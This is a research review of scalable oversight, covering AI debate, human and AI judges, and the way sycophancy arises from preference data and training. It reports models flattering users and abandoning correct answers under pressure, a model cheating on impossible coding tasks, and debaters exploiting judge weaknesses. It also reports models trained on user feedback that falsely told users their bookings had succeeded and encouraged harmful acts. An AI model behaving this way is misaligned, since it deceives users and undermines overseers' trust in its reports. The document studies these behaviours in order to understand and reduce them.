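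The tasks were 976 programming contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. Tests and stored solutions showed which answers were correct.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". Each F1 score combines the share of the judge's uses of that label that are right with the share of answers deserving the label that receive it. If 70% of answers were correct, a judge that approved everything would be 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only 41% because it would score zero on "incorrect".

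| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |

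The critic clearly helped three pairings, and the changes in the other two were too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the gain depends partly on the instructions. A simpler prompt improved the first pairing's judge when it worked without a critic, so adding one brought only 7.3 points.

In the three pairings that improved, the false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct answers the judge rejected stayed about the same. Hearing only the proposer's defence had made judges more willing to approve answers, whether right or wrong. The critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input on which the program failed. Elasky and colleagues consider false positives the more serious error for training. Rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

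#### What the critic and the judge need

For debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Being better at checking answers than at producing them is not enough, because that was true of the critic in all five pairings. Two of the judges had little to learn from their critics. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic classified answers slightly less well than the judge did without any arguments, and in the smaller Qwen pairing, the critic was only 0.7 points better than the judge.

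The judge must also check what the critic claims. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict and recorded how often it had verified the answer for itself. In the three pairings that gained, judges verified the answer in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. The rate also fell in the smaller Qwen pairing, from 61–67% without a critic to 25–53% with one.

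Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show how much each one matters, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so a judge that simply copied the critic's verdict would have scored about as well. The experiment therefore does not show how well these judges would resist a critic that was wrong but convincing.

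#### One critique gives most of the benefit

Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. Leaving out the later arguments changed only 1% to 6% of verdicts in the successful pairings. A developer could therefore get similar labels at lower cost from one answer, one critique and one judgment. On the code problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not produce as large a gain, so extra computation alone does not explain the benefit.

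Elasky and colleagues labelled answers but did not train a model on the labels. Training would favour arguments that win the judge's approval, so a critic that helps at first might become misleading. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two other 2026 studies that did train models through debate. In one, training raised accuracy on mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, debate-trained models exploited flaws in the reward less often than models trained on ordinary AI feedback.

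### Trials with human judges

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early trial in which people answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. These participants did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without it. Later trials looked more closely at what happens when the assistant is wrong.

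In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised participants' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

The small change under consultancy hides a large effect on people's opinions. Judging by Rahman and colleagues' figures, the share of judges who agreed with the consultant rose from 62% to 84% when it was right and from 39% to 63% when it was wrong. The consultant therefore gained about as much approval for false claims as for true ones.

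Carro and colleagues tested less familiar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. They gave the debaters no private evidence and chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while consultancy again brought no improvement. Weighted voting by groups of judges raised accuracy further, from 45.8% to 65.3%. The 507 participants were split across five experiments, so each result comes from only about a hundred people.

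Debate was less reliable with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but that drop could be due to chance. When groups of similar judges deliberated, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. In more diverse groups, they were more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

Whether truth is easier to defend than falsehood also depends on what the audience already believes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people had little confidence in their first answer, AI models were as persuasive arguing for false claims as for true ones. Arguments for false claims worked less well on people who were already confident of the truth. But people were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those answers were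 wrong.

Evaluators' accuracy also depends on the form the help takes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked claims about which an AI fact-checker was unsure. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, people who saw only the evidence it had found were accurate 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When its verdict was wrong, they did about as well as people without help (64.0% against 61.5%). Showing people the verdict led them to rely on it too much, so they were more accurate than the evidence-only group when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

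*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also examined questions on which a model was unsure. The most helpful form of assistance it tested raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right but did not significantly raise it where the model was wrong. Experts miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's scores for teaching videos, and some of the scores contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores. When a score was off by four points, they caught the error 55% of the time.

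### Experts who only rule out answers

Some questions cover more fields than any one evaluator knows. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the illness is not heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such limited judgments in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*. For a multiple-choice question with K options, each belonging to a different field, they pick an option at random and ask an expert in that field whether it is the answer. Usually the expert says no, which rules out one option.

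This is a weak check on any single answer. With four options, a wrong answer has only a one-in-three chance of being the option that the expert ruled out. But because the option was picked at random, the share of errors that escape is known, and a formula can correct for it. If q is the share of the system's answers that differ from the ruled-out option, then

estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

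For example, if there are four options and q is 90%, the estimated accuracy is 70%. The other 30% of answers are wrong, and the experts caught a third of them.

The method requires more judgments. Matching the precision of one label that gives the right answer takes 1 + (K − 2)/accuracy labels that each rule out an option, where K is the number of options. That is about 3.9 labels for a system with 70% accuracy on four-option questions, and 71 for a system with 20% accuracy on 16-option questions. Yin and colleagues tested a case close to the second, in which a model had to identify a company's industry from its financial report. They recommend combining many labels that rule out an option with a few that give the right answer.

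The researchers also used the estimates to guide programs that automatically search for better ways to combine calls to a language model. The resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on three sets of questions, so the signal can also help improve a system. However, the researchers derived the experts' judgments from answer keys, so no real expert took part and the simulated experts never ruled out a right answer by mistake. The method also requires a list of possible answers that divides neatly between fields, which many open-ended tasks lack.

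### Work whose quality nobody can readily check

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, consider tasks that lack even such a list. Their example is a plan for AI agents to do a growing share of the research on whether more capable AI systems are safe. The research would produce an overall assessment of the risk that the next system secretly pursues its own goals. They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

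They call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Human judgment is systematically flawed on others, such as deciding what tests of a weaker model imply about a stronger one that would be too dangerous to test directly.

Approval training tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss, and Bowkis and colleagues expect further difficulties. Agents may make mistakes that a person would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They may also produce more research than reviewers can read carefully, or use arguments that people cannot follow.

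An assessment can be wrong even when the individual studies are sound. Suppose ten studies find no danger, and each had a 30% chance of missing a real one. If the studies were independent, the chance that all ten would miss a real danger would be about six in a million. But if they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten would miss the danger if the assumption were false, the chance is at least 10%. Studies by copies of the same model are especially likely to share assumptions, and reviewers may not know which ones.

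Many sciences eventually correct such errors because later experiments contradict them, which is how physicists came to give up the luminiferous aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. But an overconfident safety assessment might lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

Debate may not be enough for these tasks. It breaks a claim into steps that a judge can check, but some of the steps here are judgments on which experts disagree. The judge must also combine many uncertain conclusions without knowing how much their errors overlap, and Bowkis and colleagues believe no existing method handles this well. They accept that breaking up a task still helps if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but it is still unknown how often this is true of safety research.

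Bowkis and colleagues present an argument but no new experiment. They cite cases of misbehaviour in current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7's attempts to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. But because people detected these cases, they can't show how many errors go unnoticed. To study that, they suggest giving non-experts tasks that experts can judge, or having agents redo completed research projects whose results are too recent to be in the models' training data.

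## What preference data and training stages show

Most of the experiments so far tested evaluators on tasks that researchers had built. Preference data from ordinary training show what evaluators reward when nobody has planted an error. But they can't show whether training on those choices creates a fault or preserves one the model already had. To find out, researchers need to score the same model after each stage of training. Research on both questions has concentrated on sycophancy.

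### Early evidence on agreement and confidence

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

To find out whether approval had taught the assistants to do this, the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices. They used GPT-4 to compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that a crowdworker chose the reply. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the chance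 by more than about six percentage points. Crowdworkers also favoured truthful replies.

Preferences for truth and for agreement conflict when the user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues assembled 266 misconceptions and compared replies that corrected them with replies that endorsed them, which had been selected from thousands of candidates to be as appealing as possible. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

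Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N selection reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy tracked, but two kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier training had probably contributed. Later accounts often omit this qualification.

Confidence can also mislead evaluators. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of AI outputs and another mark specific kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so they can be hard to detect from a single score.

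The researchers then instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 of the outputs themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive text than in cautious text. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The researchers' labels are an imperfect standard because the researchers knew what they were testing. But a separate check also suggests that a poor overall impression of a reply affected how crowdworkers judged its facts. They marked replies written for a different request as less factual, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request.

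Assertive outputs also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Training on such scores may therefore make models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that an RLHF-trained Llama 2 model sounded more assertive than other models of equal rated quality, but they call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways.

### Why agreement with a valid claim is not a fault

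Suppose 80% of users' claims are right, and an evaluator sees two replies to each claim, one agreeing and one disagreeing. An evaluator who always chose the correct reply would choose the agreeing one 80% of the time. If all agreement counted as sycophancy, this evaluator would look strongly biased, and a model trained to agree less would learn to contradict people who are right.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement, meaning endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction, qualification or resistance. In one of their examples, a landlord ignored black mould and the user's daughter fell ill, so the user plans to ruin the landlord's ratings with reviews from several accounts. A good reply can accept that the anger is justified and still object to the fake reviews.

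The researchers, who work at Meta, used a language model to grade replies. The grader labels how well evidence supports each claim, then rates the reply on a seven-point scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Failing to challenge a claim that needs correction counts as inappropriate agreement, and strongly challenging a valid claim counts as inappropriate pushback. The grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

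### What evaluators chose in three datasets

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied this method to 41,783 graded instances from three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, users judged replies to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four replies, which the researchers split into pairs.

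The table gives the agreeability margin, which is the share of pairs where the preferred reply was more agreeable minus the share where it was less agreeable. The last two rows, calculated from the researchers' figures, cover pairs where exactly one reply had the fault.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, all claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
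| Margin, contested moral claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Margin, invalid moral claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| How often evaluators chose the reply with inappropriate agreement | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| How often evaluators chose the reply with inappropriate pushback | 41% | 26% | 39% |

Evaluators preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and in all three datasets the most common result was a tie. Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims, which is appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally like agreement.

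The last two rows are less reassuring. Evaluators tended to reject replies that wrongly challenged the user, but not replies that wrongly agreed. In Community Alignment they were indifferent between replies with and without inappropriate agreement, and in the other two datasets they slightly preferred replies with it. A reward model trained on these choices would learn to avoid wrongly challenging the user but would get little or no signal against wrongly agreeing.

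The datasets differed most on invalid claims about morality or relationships. Chatbot Arena users favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's evaluators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people are more biased toward agreement when they judge replies to their own prompts. But the three datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who judges. When Arena users had invited criticism, they favoured the less agreeable reply by 3.5 points across all kinds of invalid claims.

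These margins also need careful interpretation because one reply can be more agreeable than another without endorsing anything false. A gentle correction scores higher than a blunt one, so some of the 23.4 points may reflect a preference for tact. The researchers report results only for categories with more than 100 comparisons. For a category just above that threshold, the margin of error would be around 14 points if half the comparisons were ties.

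Two other AI graders also found that preferred replies were more agreeable on average in all three datasets. But any two graders disagreed in 22% to 29% of cases about whether a reply showed inappropriate agreement. If grading errors are unrelated to the evaluators' choices, they make real preferences look weaker than they are, so the true bias toward inappropriate agreement could be somewhat larger than the table suggests.

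### What reward models add to human preferences

A reward model can also have biases that its human evaluators don't share. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separated model biases from human ones by showing people and models the same pairs of replies. They studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote a reply to exaggerate it, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

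Averaged over the five features, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if both chose at random. Some conflict is normal, since people also disagree with one another, but noise alone can't explain why the rate was only about 15% for lists and above 50% for jargon and vagueness. People and reward models both favored lists, but the reward models favored jargon and vague claims far more than people did.

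The bias toward length was milder. The models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time, although the rewriting was meant to add words but no substance. Longer answers are often more complete, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

A slight human preference may become a strong one in a reward model. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two replies contained jargon, evaluators chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. If jargon alone caused this preference, it would add about 0.18 points to a reply's score under the Bradley-Terry formula. This small bonus decides the ranking whenever two replies are otherwise equal. A reward model may therefore almost never choose the plain version, even though a person with the same average preference often would. Best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning then uses the model's ranking.

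For lists, the corresponding figure in the training data was 65.5%, and the models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time in the experiment. The paper describes the training labels as human, but they come from a collection of several datasets. If models made some of those labels, the labels could already contain the biases that the researchers attribute to learning from people.

Reward models scored the sycophantic version higher about as often as people preferred it, but often on different pairs, and they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. When used as evaluators, the large language models Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing human evaluators with these models would therefore have increased the reward for flattery.

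Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the reward models' biases by training them on extra pairs in which the reply people had rejected also had an exaggerated feature, such as jargon. Average conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a standard test of reward models barely changed. Most of the improvement was on vagueness and jargon. Conflict over lists and sycophancy rose by about four or five points, because the models had not overvalued those features to begin with and the extra training made them undervalue them.

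### When a rubric rewards agreement

Developers who use AI evaluators often give them written criteria, which can unintentionally reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

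They then trained Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, on an AI judge's verdicts. For each of 20 values, they trained one version with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the versions trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for the versions trained to favour the opposite and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values, and the average gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps to almost three at the end.

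This is direct evidence that training on approval can add sycophancy, because the two versions differed only in the criteria for approval. But the researchers chose these 20 values because they were likely to make a judge favour agreement. When they picked 20 values at random, the effects went in both directions. Even in the selected cases, most of the inappropriate agreement was also present under the opposite rubric. The experiment used one small model, so the size of the effect in commercial systems is unknown.

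### Sycophancy before and after preference training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) asked when sycophancy first appears in training. They studied the model families SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion), whose developers had released the model from each training stage. All three had learned from example answers before preference training, which used direct alignment methods with no separate reward model.

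The researchers gave every version three tests:

- SycEval asks mathematical and medical questions and then presses the model with arguments for a different answer. The score is the share of these challenges that turn a correct answer into an incorrect one.
- The Perez test presents a user with stated opinions and asks the model for its own view. A score of 50% means that the model sides with the user no more often than against.
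- ELEPHANT asks for personal advice. The score measures how often the model validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem.

| Test | Model | After pre-training | After example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
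| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons (by 4.2 percentage points on average), lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. Across all nine, the score rose by about 0.3 points on average. Training on example answers raised the ELEPHANT scores by 27 to 35 points. Most of the sycophancy that these tests measure was therefore present before preference training began.

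The scores after pre-training are the least reliable, because at that stage models often continue a text instead of answering. For the ELEPHANT scores in that column, the researchers counted only coherent replies, which were fewer than half. This affects how much sycophancy they can attribute to pre-training, but not the comparison before and after preference training.

Three of the four increases were in OLMo 3, whose score rose on every test. This suggests that the effect depends on the preference data and training method, and an average over three families can hide such differences. OLMo 3's largest increase after the example-answer stage was 11.7 points in its Perez score, during the final stage, which used checkable rewards. It is unclear why such training would make a model side with users' opinions, but the increase shows that agreement can rise without an evaluator directly rewarding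 it.

#### Agreement and factual error

Only SycEval measures whether a model abandons a correct answer. The other two tests count behaviour that may be appropriate, such as sharing a reasonable opinion or comforting someone in distress. ELEPHANT includes posts in which an online community judged the writer at fault, but a kind reply may still give honest advice.

SycEval also records how often a model gives up a wrong answer when the user argues for the right one. A model that yields to everyone would score high on both measures, and a stubborn one would score low on both. Reading them together gives a clearer picture of what preference training did:

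| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 53.4% → 48.0% | 77.1% → 74.1% |
| OLMo 3 | 60.5% → 63.8% | 76.4% → 71.2% |
| Tülu 3 | 50.9% → 45.1% | 70.0% → 78.5% |

After the same broad kind of training, the Tülu 3 family got better at telling good objections from bad ones, OLMo 3 got worse, and SmolLM3 simply yielded less to objections. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite a 2026 *Nature* article in which Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

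#### Tracing sycophancy in the training data

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy inside the models. They calculated a "sycophancy direction", the average difference between a model's internal activity when it gave an answer that matched the user's opinion and when it gave the opposite answer. Adding this direction to the model's activity made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 noticeably more sycophantic, but it barely affected OLMo 3 when added at the layer they had selected.

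The researchers then measured how strongly each training example activated the direction. On average, preference data and example answers activated it similarly in SmolLM3, while preference data activated it more in OLMo 3 and less in Tülu 3. The models saw 7 to 43 times as many example answers as preference pairs, and the four datasets with the highest activation in each family consisted of example answers. They infer that models encounter more sycophancy in example answers than in preference data.

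This evidence is weaker than the test scores. In OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the highest-scoring dataset was a set of math exercises about people, such as a Mr. Johnson who weighs his cattle or takes his children swimming. These exercises contain no false beliefs that an answer could endorse, so the direction may partly reflect cheerful language and named characters. The researchers caution that a high score does not prove that a dataset causes sycophancy.

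### Whose preferences the models learned

*Don't Blame The Preferences* tested a stage of training, although its title suggests a verdict on human judgment. Yang and colleagues do not report what share of the preference labels came from people. One of the four groups in OLMo 3's preference data is named "llm_judged", and others have names that refer to synthetic conversations, which suggests that models made at least some of the labels. The results can't show what training on human choices alone would have done.

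The researchers ran a limited check on pairs of human-written replies from which Reddit users had chosen one. These replies scored lower on the sycophancy direction than either the example answers or the preference data, though part of the difference probably comes from the style of human writing. Comparing the chosen replies with the rejected ones avoids this problem. The chosen replies scored slightly higher in all three families, but they did so in only about 52% of pairs, so any preference for sycophancy was very weak.

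Approval may also have shaped the example answers. Many of them came from advanced models that had already had preference training. If those models had learned to flatter, a new model could pick up the habit from their answers before it saw any preference data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this influence. Their results show where sycophancy increased in these three training pipelines, but the original cause may lie in the training of the models that supplied the examples.

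If a model inherits sycophancy from its examples, collecting better human ratings will not remove it unless those ratings favour correction. The choices in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena did not, since evaluators slightly preferred inappropriate agreement. Sharma and colleagues argued that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it from Claude 2 during reinforcement learning, but the sycophancy persisted.

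### When preference training amplifies the bias

The mixed results are compatible with the theorem by Shapira and colleagues that optimisation amplifies agreement only where agreeing answers earn higher rewards. Because reward models favour agreement on only some prompts, training could increase agreement on those and reduce it on the rest. The theorem also covers only the change from a starting model, not how sycophantic that model already was, which is the main subject of Yang and colleagues' findings. Preference training also had little room to increase agreement in SmolLM3, which already sided with users in 91.8% of cases on the Perez test.

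In all three families, the chosen replies in the preference data scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones. That seems harder to reconcile with sycophancy rising consistently only in OLMo 3. The most likely explanation is that the direction measures sycophancy imperfectly and the preference pairs cover different requests from the tests. Rewarding friendly wording in one setting does not necessarily make a model give up a correct answer in another. The theorem does not cover this kind of generalisation or explain why checkable rewards increased agreement with users' opinions in OLMo 3.

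The findings may not hold for larger models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier research by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which larger language models repeated a user's preferred answer more often. Yang and colleagues studied only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and each size came from a different developer's recipe, so their results can't isolate the effect of size. The more recent commercial models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested show no simple pattern. GPT-4o Mini agreed inappropriately more often than the full GPT-4o (about 41% against 28%), but Gemini 2.5 Flash did so slightly less often than the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro (44% against 48%).

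### Agreement that depends on the user's profile

Sycophancy can also increase after training, when an assistant receives information about its user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with 3,298 messages, each written to draw inappropriate agreement. They compared each model's replies with and without a one-paragraph user profile placed immediately before the message. A matching profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini).

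A profile of a different person had little effect, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly lowered the rate of agreement. Long conversations with personal content raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they came from someone other than the fictional user. A matching profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. The extra agreement therefore seems to come from personal information close to the question, not simply from more text.

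The fictional users expressed their preferences more clearly than most real people do, so the increase is probably smaller in ordinary use. Differences between models were much larger than the effect of a profile. Without a profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% in Claude 4.6 Opus to 48% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models also agreed inappropriately more often when the user seemed closed to disagreement (34% of cases) than when the user invited criticism (14%).

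## Deployed systems trained or selected on user approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation) to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

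In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. On May 2 it gave a more detailed but more tentative explanation. The update had combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. But it called this an early assessment and published no comparison of models trained with and without the click signal, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

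A new signal could have this effect without changing the old one. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply one point above a flattering one, while the click signal scores the flattering reply two points higher. If clicks make up 20% of the total reward, the candid reply leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points.

Clicks can still be a useful signal overall. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A user may have run the code and seen it fail, or looked up a source and found that it did not exist. Such clicks identify real errors, sometimes ones a paid evaluator would have missed. But users also click thumbs-down on correct answers they didn't want to hear.

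OpenAI's checks before launch did not reveal the problem. The new model generally did well on offline tests, which score a model on prepared prompts, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in ordinary use. Clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns suggested that users liked the new version. Their approval was weak evidence of quality because the update had been trained partly to win the same kind of approval.

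Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favourable numbers and launched the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

Public complaints then helped expose the fault. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that users objected that the model had become overly obsequious. OpenAI thanked them in its first account, though it was also monitoring usage and internal signals that weekend. Users had therefore both approved of the model and helped reveal what was wrong with it. A user who clicks to rate one flattering reply may simply find it pleasant, but someone who receives lavish praise for every idea can notice the pattern and describe it in words.

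OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which should help with faults that users discover later, such as bad advice they come to regret, but not with errors they never discover.

### Why users' clicks differ from paid judgments

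User feedback has attracted interest as a training signal because it costs developers almost nothing, arrives continuously, can help them adapt a model to individual tastes, and fits their commercial interest in keeping users satisfied (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*).

Paid annotators follow instructions, usually judge someone else's request and have little personal stake in the answer. Users judge replies to their own questions, often within seconds and for whatever reason they like. They may want comfort or hope to hear that they were right in an argument, and they may click before they can know whether the advice was good. But users know things about their own lives that annotators do not, so their judgments are not always worse.

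A user's messages contain clues about the person who will rate the reply, so training on user feedback can reward tactics that work on that kind of person. When annotators rate the replies instead, the model usually has no information about who will judge it, and training can reward only tactics that work on annotators in general. Williams and colleagues note an exception for annotators who chat with the model themselves, as they did for HH-RLHF, because their messages also reveal something about them.

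### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues studied what a model learns when some users reward harmful replies. They call users "gameable" if a model can get positive feedback from them by harmful means. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that already had safety training, and ran repeated rounds of conversation, simulated thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback and retraining. The conversations covered four uses:

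- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for a harmful impulse, such as taking drugs.
- In booking conversations, users asked for a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and their later feedback depended on how it went.
- In political conversations, users wanted agreement with their views.

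When all the simulated users were gameable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The model encouraged drug use and violence, left out the drawbacks of harmful actions and agreed with extreme political views. In the booking conversations, it falsely told users that their bookings had succeeded.

The booking case shows how feedback about a real fault can reinforce the wrong behavior. The simulated users tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned an error. The error was real, but the model could not repair the tool. It could only change what it told the users, and they gave more approval to false reports of success than to honest reports of failure.

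#### Targeting a small minority

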